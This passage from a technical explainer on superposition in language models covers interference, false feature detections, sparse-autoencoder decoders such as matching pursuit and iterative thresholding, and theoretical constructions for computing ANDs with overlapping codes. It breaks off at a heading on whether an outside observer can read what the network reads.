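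In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents were active on some inputs, but the effective number was 5,600. A figure caption in the same paper gives 10,000 for that layer, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about two. The effective number also depends on the autoencoder. In a test on a small network, it levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak.

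The false-detection formulas should still use *m*, not the effective number of features. A rare feature adds little to the entropy, but a readout of the whole dictionary tests for it on every token. The feature is absent from nearly all tokens, so nearly every test could produce a false detection.

### Features that are active much of the time

Some latents are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and researchers have disagreed about whether they are training errors. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, which learned hardly any dense latents. Removing the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense ones seem to reflect something in the layer itself.

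Some dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others help set how confident the model is in its next word. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. In the last layer, 21 of them promote or suppress next words with a particular first letter. These are a fifth of that layer's dense latents, so it has about 105, or less than 1 per cent of the dictionary. Since each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, at least ten are active on an average token. The share of latents that are dense is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers.

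McDougall and colleagues, by contrast, added a penalty that removed every latent active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. If Sun and colleagues are right, the penalty changes only the autoencoder's description of the layer, and the dense activity remains and still interferes with other readouts.

However, dense features may interfere less than their frequency suggests. Most come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so an active feature lowers the readout of the other in its pair and cannot cause a false detection of it. A feature that is active on almost every token also adds nearly the same amount to a given probe each time, which a learned threshold can offset. For a feature active on a share *p* of inputs, offsetting the average reduces its contribution to the variance from p/n to p(1 − p)/n. This halves the contribution of a feature that is active half the time but barely changes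 that of a rare one.

### The estimate for one real layer

In the first row of the table, 100 features are active on 2,304 neurons, so interference has a standard deviation of √(100/2304), or 0.208. A threshold of 0.5 is 2.4 standard deviations above zero, and an absent feature exceeds it with probability 0.0082. With 16,284 absent features, this gives about 130 false detections per token. The readout misses fewer than one of the 100 active features on average.

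The autoencoder activates only about 100 latents in total, so it cannot be making 130 false detections. In the same model of random directions, a threshold of 0.69 would give 100 detections, about 93 correct and 7 false, and would miss 7 active features. Training can reach a similar compromise because these autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each latent, and the sparsity penalty applies to false activations as much as to correct ones. Training can also adjust the probe directions to avoid the most frequent sources of interference.

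But a layer may have more than 100 active features. Suppose the variance that the autoencoder fails to explain comes from further features of similar strength, also in random directions. The total would then be about 106 active features at layer 0 and 213 at layer 22. The layer 22 total is close to the 200 active latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best in earlier layers of the same model. With the threshold at 0.5, these totals would raise the estimate to 160 false detections at layer 0 and 810 at layer 22.

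### Dense inputs cause most of the errors

All of these estimates treat every token as if it had the average number of active features. Some autoencoders enforce this by keeping the same number of latents for every token. Others let the number vary, but researchers usually report only the mean.

The mean number of active features can be very misleading. Suppose that, in the layer of 1,000 neurons with random 20-neuron codes, 95 per cent of inputs have 20 active features and 5 per cent have 80. The mean is 23. For an input with 23 active features, the cover readout falsely detects a given absent feature with a probability of about 2.5 in a billion. Averaged over all inputs, the probability is about 6 in 10,000, more than 200,000 times as high. With 100,000 features, that is an average of about 60 false detections per input, instead of the 0.00025 calculated from the mean.

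Nearly all of the false detections occur on the dense 5 per cent of inputs, at about 1,200 per input. The cover readout's error rate rises so steeply with *k* that a few dense inputs produce more false detections than many sparse ones. Smaller variations in *k* also raise the error rate. If half of the inputs have 15 active features and half have 31, the average is still 23, but the error rate is about 45 times what it would be if every input had 23.

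The linear readout is much less sensitive to uneven density. With the same mixture of 20 and 80 active features, it averages about 210 false detections per input, compared with 49 at a constant density of 23. In the Gemma 2 2B layer, if half the tokens had 50 active features and half had 150, the estimate would rise from 130 to about 210.

### When related features share neurons

Some features tend to occur together, such as December, snow and presents in a text about Christmas. If neuron codes are random and unrelated to meaning, this co-occurrence does not change the average number of false detections, because any 40 codes cover about the same number of neurons. But it matters a great deal if related features also share neurons.

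We can see why by dividing the 100,000 features of the 1,000-neuron layer into 1,000 topics of 100 features each. Each topic has a random pool of 100 neurons, and we draw the 20-neuron codes of its features from that pool. The table shows the expected number of false detections per input from the cover readout when 40 features are active.

| Neuron codes | One active feature from each of 40 topics | Ten active features from each of 4 topics |
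|---|---|---|
| Random across the layer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Drawn from the topic's pool | 1.2 | 65 |

In the last case, ten active features switch on most of their topic's pool, so each absent feature in that topic has an 18 per cent chance of being falsely detected. False detections in other topics are less likely than before, because the active codes overlap so much that only 31 per cent of the layer is on. Clustering therefore shifts the errors to features that resemble the ones present. In a text about Christmas, the readout might falsely detect "Easter" but would hardly ever detect "the text is computer code".

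Training seems to arrange features according to the data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small models under each of several conditions and compared which features overlapped. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the average correlation between two models' overlap patterns was about 0.17. With global correlations in the data, it rose to between 0.80 and 0.92. Models trained separately on correlated data may therefore make similar false detections.

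Overlap is less of a problem between features that rarely or never occur together, a case that *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls incidental interference. Two such features can have opposite directions, because the layer almost never has to represent both at once. But if they pointed in similar directions, either one could cause a false detection of the other.

### When overlap helps

Overlap between related features can also make them easier to read. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a vocabulary of 10,000 common words. Each word was a feature, so they knew exactly which features were active. The networks gave "Christmas" and "December" similar directions, so each occurrence of "December" strengthened the readout of "Christmas".

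The effect was especially strong for words about the Beatles. When "Beatles" was alone in the input, the network could hardly reconstruct it. In real passages, the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance, and related words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words occurred without "Beatles", a negative bias and a ReLU suppressed the false detection.

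Frequent words depended less on this filtering. In a network with 800 neurons, a linear readout alone could recover the 522 most frequent words to a set accuracy, while another 4,073 words also needed a nonlinear step to reach that accuracy.

A simple calculation shows when such an overlap reduces errors. Suppose that "December" adds an amount *c* to the readout of "Christmas". It adds this whether or not the text mentions Christmas, so the effect is the same as lowering the threshold by *c*. Let *p* be the share of texts with "December" that also mention Christmas, and let σ² be the variance of all other interference. With a threshold of 0.5, the overlap that minimises errors on these texts is

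c = σ² × ln(p / (1 − p)).

For σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the best overlap is about 0.09. It lowers the overall error rate on texts with "December" from 0.62 to 0.35 per cent, but raises false detections among those that do not mention Christmas from 0.6 to 2 per cent. An overlap of 0.3 is too large, because it raises these false detections to 16 per cent and the overall error rate to 1.6 per cent. The best overlap grows with σ², so related features are more useful as evidence when there is more interference.

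Unusual combinations lose this benefit. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", which lacks the usual support from "December". A readout that relies on context is therefore more likely to miss a feature in an unfamiliar setting and to report it falsely in a familiar one.

### Strong and weak features

Active features also differ in strength, and they seem to differ greatly in language models. Vompa compared latents from the language model Qwen3-4B with latents from CLIP, which processes images. In Qwen3-4B, a few latents were extremely strong and the rest fell off steeply, while strengths in CLIP were more even.

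For a feature of strength *s*, the effective number of interfering features is the sum of the squared strengths of all active features, divided by *s*². Suppose the 2,304-neuron layer has 100 active features, the strongest has strength 1, and each of the others is 5 per cent weaker than the one before. The squared strengths add up to about 10, so the strongest feature is as hard to read as if about ten equally strong features were active. The 50th feature has a strength of 0.08 and is as hard to read as if nearly 1,600 features of that strength were active.

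No single threshold works well for both strong and weak features. A threshold of 0.5 produces practically no false detections, but it finds only about the 14 strongest features. Lowering it to half the strength of the 50th-strongest feature produces about 4,400 false detections per token.

Vompa states the general condition for a threshold that makes no errors. The weakest active feature must be stronger than the largest interference on any absent feature plus the largest interference on any active feature. In this example, the highest readout among the absent features is typically about 0.26, and 73 of the 100 active features are weaker than that. Learning a separate threshold for each feature helps if some features are always weak, but not if the same feature is strong on one input and weak on another.

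## Can a better decoder remove the false detections?

A better decoder can remove many false detections, because some of them come from the readout, not the stored information. The cover readout and the linear probe test each feature separately, so they report an absent feature even when other features account for all the activity that seems to support it. A decoder that compares features with one another can often correct this. In the layer of 1,000 neurons and 100,000 features, it should be able to recover about 43 active features from graded activity, up from about 13. However, it needs an accurate list of every feature's code or direction, and nobody has such a list for a real language model.

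### Reporting a feature only when nothing else explains a neuron

For on/off neurons, Aldridge, Baldassini and Johnson (2013), in *Group testing algorithms*, introduced a decoder called "definite defectives". It works in three steps.

1. Rule out every feature whose code includes a neuron that is off, as the cover readout does. The remaining features are the candidates.
2. Check each neuron that is on. If only one candidate uses it, report that candidate.
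3. Treat every other feature as absent.

This decoder never makes a false detection. An active feature must have switched the neuron on, and the first step never removes an active feature, so if only one candidate remains for that neuron, it must be active. But the decoder can miss an active feature if every one of its neurons also belongs to another candidate. Both outcomes occur in the French recipe that mentions no dog, where every neuron except neuron 5 is on.

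| Feature | Neuron code | Active? | Cover readout | Definite defectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is in French | 1, 2, 4 | yes | reported | reported |
| The text is a recipe | 3, 4, 6 | yes | reported | missed |
| The text mentions a dog | 1, 3, 6 | no | reported (false detection) | not reported |
| The text is a poem | 2, 5, 6 | no | not reported | not reported |

Neuron 5 rules out "poem", which leaves French as the only candidate that uses neuron 2. "Recipe" shares neurons 3 and 6 with "dog" and neuron 4 with French, so the decoder cannot confirm it. In the seven-item example from the survey by Aldridge and colleagues, the decoder confirms items 2 and 4, which together account for every positive test. It leaves out item 7, which the cover readout reports even though the tests do not determine whether it is defective.

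Two other decoders try to find the features that definite defectives misses. Sequential COMP starts from the confirmed features and repeatedly adds the candidate that accounts for the most unexplained neurons. Smallest satisfying set searches for the fewest features that would produce exactly the observed pattern. Neither can determine which features are active in the French recipe, because French with "recipe" and French with "dog" switch on the same five neurons.

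The search for the smallest set is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large problem. Aldridge, Baldassini and Johnson compared the decoders in simulations of random tests on 500 items, 10 of them defective. With around 100 tests, the definite defectives decoder far outperformed the cover readout, and sequential COMP came very close to the exhaustive search with much less computation.

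To see how much this helps in the layer of 1,000 neurons with random 20-neuron codes, we can estimate how often every neuron in an active feature's code is also in the code of at least one other candidate.

| Active features, *k* | False detections per input, cover readout | Missed detections per input, definite defectives |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 12 | about 0.2 |
| 60 | 86 | about 33 |
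| 80 | 1,200 | 80 |

At *k* = 50, the decoder removes the 12 false detections but misses one active feature in about every five inputs. At *k* = 80, it reports no features. About 30 of the 1,200 absent candidates use each neuron that is on, so an active feature is never the only candidate for a neuron.

No other decoder of these on/off neurons could reliably identify all 80 features. There are about 2^934 possible sets of 80 features but only about 2^720 patterns in which roughly 80 per cent of the neurons are on, so most patterns must fit an enormous number of sets.

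### When a short list is enough

Reporting a few absent features is sometimes acceptable, as long as the list is short and includes every active one. Group testers call a set of codes list-disjunct if it guarantees this. The codes must ensure that for any *k* active features and any *l* + 1 absent ones, at least one of the absent features has a neuron that is off. The cover readout then makes at most *l* false detections and misses no active features.

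*Combinatorial Group Testing and Sparse Recovery Schemes with Near-Optimal Decoding Time* explains that this weaker guarantee needs fewer tests than a disjunct code, by roughly a factor of *k*. When *l* = *k*, the list never has more than 2*k* features, and a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough for every input, including inputs chosen to cause errors.

In a laboratory, a second round of individual tests can then remove the false entries. The equivalent for a neural network is less clear. Reading the same neurons again adds no information, so the extra evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the input text or another layer.

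### Subtracting the features already found

Graded activity often contains the information that on/off activity loses. Suppose each of the six neurons has an activity equal to the number of active features that use it. A French recipe then gives neuron 4 an activity of two and neurons 1, 2, 3 and 6 an activity of one. A French text about a dog gives neuron 1 an activity of two and neurons 2, 3, 4 and 6 an activity of one. If all three features are active, neurons 1, 3, 4 and 6 all have an activity of two. The same five neurons are on in all three cases, so an on/off readout cannot distinguish them, but the graded activities make them easy to tell apart.

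Compressed sensing theory describes when this works in general. Two sets of *k* active features can be distinguished if their sums differ, and the difference involves at most 2*k* feature directions. Recovery is therefore possible in principle if no combination of 2*k* or fewer directions cancels to zero. To tolerate noise, the combinations must also stay well away from zero. Random directions almost always meet this stronger condition when the number of neurons is a large enough multiple of k log(m/k). *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proved that stable recovery needs at least this many neurons, up to a constant factor.

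*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active, in which a decoder that compares features needs about 920 neurons and linear probes that must work on every input need about 20,000. Both figures come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to one, so they are a better guide to the size of the gap than to the size of a real layer.

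Matching pursuit is one of the simplest decoders of this kind.

1. Read every feature with a linear probe.
2. Pick the feature with the strongest readout.
3. Multiply that feature's direction by its readout and subtract the result from the activations. What remains is called the residual.
4. Repeat the process on the residual until almost nothing is left or the list has reached a set length.

Suppose French is active with strength 1 and "recipe" with strength 0.4, and their directions are at right angles. "Dog" is absent, but its direction overlaps with the French direction by 0.6 and with the "recipe" direction by 0.5. The readouts change as follows.

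| Stage | French | Recipe | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| First readout | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| After subtracting French | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After subtracting recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single threshold works on the first row, because the absent "dog" has a stronger readout than the active "recipe". Subtracting French removes the 0.6 it contributed to "dog", and "recipe" becomes the strongest remaining feature.

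The same effect helps in a large layer. With 40 active features of strength 1 in random directions on 1,000 neurons, the weakest active feature typically reads about 0.57 and the strongest absent one about 0.87, so no threshold can separate active features from absent ones. But the first step of matching pursuit is correct as long as the strongest active feature, at about 1.43, exceeds the strongest absent one. Each correct subtraction then reduces the interference for the next step. When one active feature is left, the strongest absent feature reads about 0.14.

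The decoder can still pick a false feature at an early step. If French and "recipe" both have strength 1, the reading for "dog" is 1.1, so matching pursuit picks "dog" first. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit can correct this, because it re-estimates the strengths of all the chosen features after each pick. It picks "recipe" second and French third, and then reduces its estimate for "dog" to zero. If it stops after two picks, it reports "dog" and "recipe" and misses French.

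Fletcher and Rangan (2011), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, proved that about 2k ln(m − k) random measurements are enough for this variant to find the active features, with a probability that approaches one as *m* grows. For 1,000 neurons and 100,000 features, the formula allows about 43 active features, though it is only a rough guide at this size and assumes negligible noise. Zhang (2010), in *Sparse Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit under RIP*, gave a guarantee that covers every possible input, showing that a number of random measurements proportional to k ln(m) is enough for stable recovery.

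Iterative hard thresholding adjusts the strengths of all the features together instead of choosing features one at a time. It starts from a first estimate and repeats three steps.

1. Subtract the activity that the current estimate predicts from the actual activations.
2. Read every feature from this residual and add a fraction of each readout to the feature's estimated strength.
3. Keep the *k* largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

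Iterative hard thresholding can remove a feature it listed by mistake once better estimates of the other features account for that feature's activity. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, proved that the method has near-optimal error guarantees and tolerates noise. The number of rounds it takes depends only on the logarithm of a signal-to-noise ratio.

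These guarantees require directions that overlap much less than those in the small example. In that example, the method settles on French at 0.81 and "dog" at 0.31 if it starts from zero, keeps two features and adds each readout in full. "Recipe" never becomes strong enough to replace "dog". Matching pursuit solves the same example because French is much stronger than "recipe", which makes the first pick correct. *Signal-Dependent Performance Analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Exact Sparse Recovery* (Wen, Zhang and Yu, 2020) studies how matching pursuit's chance of success depends on the signal, and Vompa cites it as evidence that matching pursuit does well when feature strengths fall off steeply.

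### Sparse autoencoders as decoders

A standard sparse autoencoder makes only the first of these passes. Its encoder takes one weighted sum per latent and applies a threshold, so Vompa argues that it has the same limits as linear reading. Some versions keep only the *k* largest readouts, which adapts the threshold to each input but doesn't subtract interference. If a model stores features more densely than linear probes can read, such an autoencoder may fail to recover them even though the activations contain the information.

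*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds matching pursuit into the encoder. The autoencoder picks one latent at a time, subtracts its contribution and picks the next from the residual. Training adjusts the latents' directions to suit this procedure. An extra step never increases the reconstruction error, so a researcher can change the number of active latents without retraining.

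The first test used artificial data with 20 known features. Eleven were parent features, and three of those had three child features each. When the features overlapped little, two standard autoencoders mixed the children's directions with their parents'. A third design kept the two levels apart but distorted the relations between children of the same parent. Only the matching-pursuit version recovered both kinds of structure, although it also did worse when the features overlapped a lot. On four image models, it explained more of the variance in the activations than the other autoencoders did with the same number of active latents.

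Costa and colleagues also measured the largest total overlap that a group of latents had with any other latent. It was higher in the matching-pursuit dictionaries than in the standard ones, but lower among the latents that were active together. Using these directions as ordinary linear probes, without the matching-pursuit decoder, would therefore probably produce more interference than using the standard ones.

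Vompa's autoencoder uses iterative hard thresholding. A standard encoder makes the first estimate, and each later round computes a correction from the residual, scales it by a learned step size and keeps at most *k* latents. Matching pursuit ideally takes exactly one step per active feature, so it helps to know how many features are active. The number of rounds in Vompa's design doesn't depend on *k*.

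In tests on artificial data with 1,024 features, 128 neurons and up to 49 active features, Vompa found that repeated correction could recover features beyond the limits of linear reading. The next test used the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B. Each autoencoder had 32 active latents and a dictionary four times the width of the layer. The "added loss" in the table is the increase in the model's prediction error when the autoencoder's output replaces the original activations.

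| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Iterative thresholding, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Iterative thresholding, 8 rounds | 75.8% | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| Iterative thresholding, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Both methods helped on CLIP. On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half, while eight or more rounds of iterative thresholding left it higher than a single pass did. Vompa attributes the difference to the few extremely strong latents in Qwen3-4B, which matching pursuit can subtract before detecting weaker ones.

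All five autoencoders explained about 99.9 per cent of the variance on Qwen3-4B, but their added losses differed by a factor of three. Autoencoders that explain nearly the same variance can therefore differ greatly in how well they preserve what the model uses. Neither measure counts false detections, because nobody knows which features are truly active in these models.

The better decoders also need much more computation. Each round of iterative thresholding takes about as much as a full pass through a standard autoencoder, and 32 steps of matching pursuit take about as much as 16 rounds. At those settings, either method needs more than ten times the computation of a single pass for every token. Four rounds of iterative thresholding need about five times as much as a single pass.

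### New combinations of features

An encoder that learns from examples may rely on features that usually occur together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether this causes errors on unfamiliar combinations. They generated artificial activations from known features and withheld certain combinations from training. For example, an autoencoder might be trained on features 1 and 2 together, and on 2 and 3 together, but never on 1 and 3 together. The task was to determine whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5.

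They compared autoencoders and linear probes with FISTA, a faster relative of iterative thresholding. FISTA solves each input from scratch, finding feature strengths that reproduce the activations while keeping the sum of those strengths small. Given the true feature directions, it was about 97 per cent accurate on the withheld combinations for every dictionary size from 50 to 10,000 features. The activations therefore contained information that a suitable decoder could recover.

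The results were much worse when the directions also had to be learned. With up to 500 features, FISTA with a learned dictionary reached 92 per cent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. With larger dictionaries, FISTA was less accurate than the probe. At 5,000 features, the cosine similarity between the learned and true directions was only about 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match.

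Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept a sparse autoencoder's learned directions and replaced only its encoder with FISTA. This did not meaningfully improve recovery. They concluded that the dictionary is the main obstacle, because no decoder can make up for badly wrong directions.

Part of the gains that Vompa and Costa and colleagues found with better encoders may come from a better dictionary, because those encoders were in place during training and also influenced which directions the autoencoder learned. This may explain why their gains seem to conflict with the point above.

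More data helped in one small test with 100 features, 10 active at once and 47 neurons. With 1,000 training examples, the correlation between the true strengths and those recovered by FISTA with a learned dictionary rose from about 0.5 to 0.98. The standard autoencoders did not match it, however many examples they were trained on.

On real language models, the differences were small. In eight text-classification tasks on Gemma 2 2B, classifiers that used the FISTA strengths averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.6 per cent for classifiers that used a standard autoencoder and 95.6 per cent for linear probes on the raw activations. These tasks did not withhold any combinations, so they don't show whether the advantage on new combinations carries over to language models.

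### When the true feature is missing from the dictionary

Comparing features can create a false detection if the dictionary is incomplete. Suppose the researcher in the example with six on/off neurons has never identified the "recipe" feature. The French recipe still switches on neurons 3 and 6. "Dog" is now the only candidate that uses them, so definite defectives reports it as certain. The proof that this decoder never makes a false detection holds only if the dictionary includes every feature that can be active.

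Graded decoders have the same weakness. In the earlier example with overlapping directions, suppose French and "recipe" both have strength 1, but "recipe" is missing from the dictionary. The best fit that uses only French and "dog" gives "dog" a strength of 0.78 and reduces French to 0.53. It attributes much of the activity from "recipe" to "dog", even though the text never mentions a dog. A linear probe for French would still return exactly 1, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the dictionary.

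In this example, the fit leaves a residual of about 30 per cent of the squared activity, which suggests that something is missing. But autoencoders for real models normally leave some activity unexplained too, so a large residual does not show which detections are wrong. The residual can also be small when the decoder has attributed a weak feature's activity to another feature.

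## How can a network compute with overlapping codes without errors building up?

A network can stop errors from building up by setting weak interference in its activations to zero between layers. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that this can work without any errors, even with far more features than neurons, if very few features are active at once. But computing with features takes many more neurons than storing them, and an outside observer may not be able to read every feature the network can.

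### How errors could multiply with depth

A decoder outside the network can spend many steps on a single layer, but each layer inside the network has to use the previous layer's features almost immediately, and it passes its errors to the next layer.

A network could stack many copies of the layer in which 1,000 neurons represent 100,000 features with random codes of 20 neurons. Each layer would apply the cover readout to the previous layer and encode every detected feature, real or false, with a new random code. If every step produced the average number of false detections, 40 active features would become 43 after three layers, 48 after five and 92 after seven. Two layers later, the readout would detect all 100,000 features. With 30 active features at the start, this would take more than a hundred layers.

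### Computing an AND in a shared code

Adler and Shavit study networks that compute many ANDs at once. Each output feature is active when two particular input features are both active. For example, "French recipe" is active when "French" and "recipe" both are. The *m* input features are in superposition, and so are the *m'* output features. In the simplest version, each input belongs to only one AND and at most two inputs are active.

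1. **Write the inputs.** Each input feature gets a random code with an expected size of about log *m* neurons, up to a constant factor. A neuron's activity is the number of active features that use it.
2. **Read them.** The average activity over a feature's code is at least 1 if the feature is active. For an absent feature it is at most of the order of 1/log *m*, because two codes rarely share more than a few neurons. A threshold of one half therefore tells the two cases apart.
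3. **Route each pair to a shared code.** Each AND gets its own random code in the next layer, and both of its inputs add their readings to every neuron in that code.
4. **Combine.** Each neuron has a bias of −1 and a ReLU. If both inputs are active, the neurons in the shared code receive 2 and output 1. If only one is active, they receive 1 and output 0.
5. **Clean up.** The network averages over each shared code, writes the result into a fresh random code for the output feature, and rounds every neuron to 0 or 1.

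Adler and colleagues later found the same kind of shared code in the small trained network described earlier.

For example, a network might use five neurons to compute two ANDs, "French recipe" and "poem about a dog". The first uses neurons 1, 2 and 3, and the second uses neurons 3, 4 and 5, so the two codes share neuron 3.

| Active inputs | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neuron 3 | Neurons 4 and 5 | Average for "French recipe" | Average for "poem about a dog" |
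|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, recipe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| French, dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| French only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, French and "dog" both feed into neuron 3 and switch it on, although neither AND is true. The averages stay below one half, so a threshold gives the right answer in every row. The method also tolerates some error in the readings. If each absent input read as 0.1 instead of 0, the averages in the second row would rise to 0.47, still below one half.

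A real layer cannot apply a threshold to each feature, because it has fewer neurons than features. Adler and Shavit multiply the reading and writing steps together in advance, so the network uses only *n* × *n* matrices and the rounding acts on neurons. This rounding sets values of at most 1/4 to 0 and values of at least 3/4 to 1.

Three-neuron codes are too short for rounding to remove the error if the fresh codes of the two outputs also share a neuron. In the second row, that neuron would receive 0.67, which would not round to zero. If the codes had ten neurons each and shared one, the shared neuron would receive 0.2, which would round to zero.

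Rounding works only while the interference is weak. It turns interference above the upper limit into full activity, so a false detection in one layer enters the next at full strength. Adler and Shavit therefore rule out false detections in every layer. A randomly drawn layer is very likely to work, and the designer can test it on every pair of active inputs and draw again if any pair fails. A layer that passes is exact for every permitted input, so a network can chain any number of such layers.

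### Features that take part in many ANDs

Some features, such as "the text is in English", probably matter for a great many combinations. In the simple version, such an input would write to the codes of all its outputs and so fill much of the layer.

Suppose two inputs each take part in *t* ANDs. Each input writes to about *t* log *m'* of the layer's *n* neurons, where *m'* is the number of outputs, so by chance the two inputs share about *t*² log² *m'*/*n* neurons. If the layer has √*m'* log *m'* neurons, this overlap reaches log *m'*, the size of a whole code, when *t* is the fourth root of *m'*. For 100,000 outputs, that is about 18 ANDs per input.

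Above this limit, Adler and Shavit give each input a larger random code that doesn't depend on its outputs, and compute the AND of two inputs from the neurons their codes share. ANDs of a common and a rare input need a mixture of the two methods. For inputs that appear in more than √*m'* ANDs (about 316 in the example), one extra neuron detects when two of them are active together and switches off the part of the network that their interference would overwhelm. Another part computes the AND of that pair.

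### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

Together, these methods can compute any *m'* ANDs of two inputs with a number of neurons proportional to √*m'* log *m'*. Adler and Shavit also prove that at least on the order of √(*m'* log *m'*) neurons are necessary. A layer of *n* neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features.

The lower limit comes from the weights, which must specify which AND goes to which output. Picking one of the 100,000! possible assignments for 100,000 ANDs takes about 1.5 million bits. Two square matrices of 8-bit weights hold 16*n*² bits, so the layer needs at least about 310 neurons. Allowing the network to be wrong on 10 per cent of a test set with one input pair per AND only reduces the information the weights must hold to about 1.2 million bits.

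Storing the features takes far fewer neurons than computing them. The Kautz-Singleton construction with 11 rows, 9 columns and polynomials of degree at most 4 fits 161,051 features onto 99 neurons, and no two active features can cause a false detection of a third. For a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed for storage grows only in proportion to log *m*. Computing the features therefore takes exponentially more neurons than storing them, so the number of features a layer can store is a poor guide to how many it can compute.

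The lower limit assumes that each weight holds a limited number of bits and that the designer fixes each output's place in advance. If the outputs may appear in any order, the weights need fewer bits. Adler and Shavit can then prove only that the number of bits grows in proportion to *m'*, provided that the network computes at most half of all possible pairs and errs on fewer than an eighth of the test inputs.

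The construction depends most on few features being active at once. To allow *k* of them, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network and divide the inputs among the copies at random. Every pair of active inputs must end up in some copy without the other *k* − 2. Each random division achieves this for a given pair with probability 1 in 2^(*k*−1), so the number of copies grows in proportion to *k* × 2^*k* × log *m*. At *k* = 20, the factor *k* × 2^*k* alone is about 21 million. Nobody has shown that every exact method needs such a large network.

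### Keeping errors small instead of removing them

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) allow every reading to be off by a small amount ε and try only to stop this error from growing. Without correction, it could grow exponentially with depth, so they follow each layer of ANDs with an error-correction layer, which works in three steps.

1. Read every feature with a weighted sum.
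2. Write each reading into a new random code of about √(*n*/*k*) neurons, adding it to some neurons and subtracting it from others.
3. Round each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. This gives the right value if the neuron's error is below one third.

Suppose only a few of the *m* features are active. Each neuron belongs to the codes of about *m*/√*n* features, so it adds up that many reading errors. Each error is about 1/√*n* with a random sign, so their sum is about √*m*/*n*^0.75. This sum has to stay below one third, so *m* can be at most on the order of *n*^1.5, compared with nearly *n*² for Adler and Shavit.

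Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, attribute the difference to how accurate each method needs its readings to be. Hänni and colleagues need every reading to be close to its true value, whereas Adler and Shavit need only the total interference to stay on the right side of a threshold. The second condition can be far easier to meet. For example, suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and a million features in random directions, with five random features active. Any linear readout that gives each feature its correct strength when it is active alone has a typical error of at least 0.07. With a threshold of one half, however, a normal approximation predicts less than one false detection per million inputs.

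In Adler and Shavit's proof, an absent feature reads as exactly zero after rounding unless its code shares a neuron with an active feature's code. Most readings therefore add no error to the next layer, whereas the proof of Hänni and colleagues has to allow for an error in every reading.

The looser method copes better with additional active features.

| | Adler and Shavit | Hänni and colleagues |
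|---|---|---|
| Neurons, few active features | √*m'* × log *m'* | *m*^(2/3), times powers of log *m* |
| Extra factor for *k* active features | *k* × 2^*k* × log *m* | *k*² |
| Inputs computed correctly | all with at most *k* active | all but a negligible share |

Even so, a factor of *k*² requires many neurons. With 100,000 features, the formula of Hänni and colleagues, ignoring constants and logarithms, gives fewer neurons than features only if at most six are active at once. Results from sparse autoencoders suggest that 100 to 300 are active in real layers. Neither result therefore shows that a language model can compute reliably with that many active features, though a trained network may still do so by using other methods or tolerating more errors.

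### Signs of error correction in language models

If a language model removes interference from its activations, small disturbances should fade as they pass through the layers. Changes along the model's own features should have more effect than equally large changes in other directions, because the model has to preserve its features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this on six language models. They rotated the activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing their overall size, and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect. The researchers found the angle at which the effect passed a set level, both for single directions and for mixtures of two. The candidate feature directions came from pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as "He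 ran home" and "She ran home".

The result is an exponent *p*. If only the size of the disturbance matters, *p* is 2 and an even mixture has the same effect as a single direction. If the model is especially sensitive to single features, *p* is higher and a mixture must be larger to have the same effect. *p* was about 2.3 for the candidate features and about 2 for random directions.

The effect is small. At *p* = 2.3, with two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to go only about 5 per cent further than a single direction, measured by the sine of the angle. If the model ignored each feature's change until it passed a fixed limit, the mixture would have to go 41 per cent further. The candidate directions may be inaccurate, which would hide some of the effect. In a small model with known features, *p* fell towards 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the test directions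 away from the true ones. The experiment is therefore evidence of some error correction that favours features, but not that real models round their activations as completely as the constructions do.

### Can an outside observer read what the network reads?

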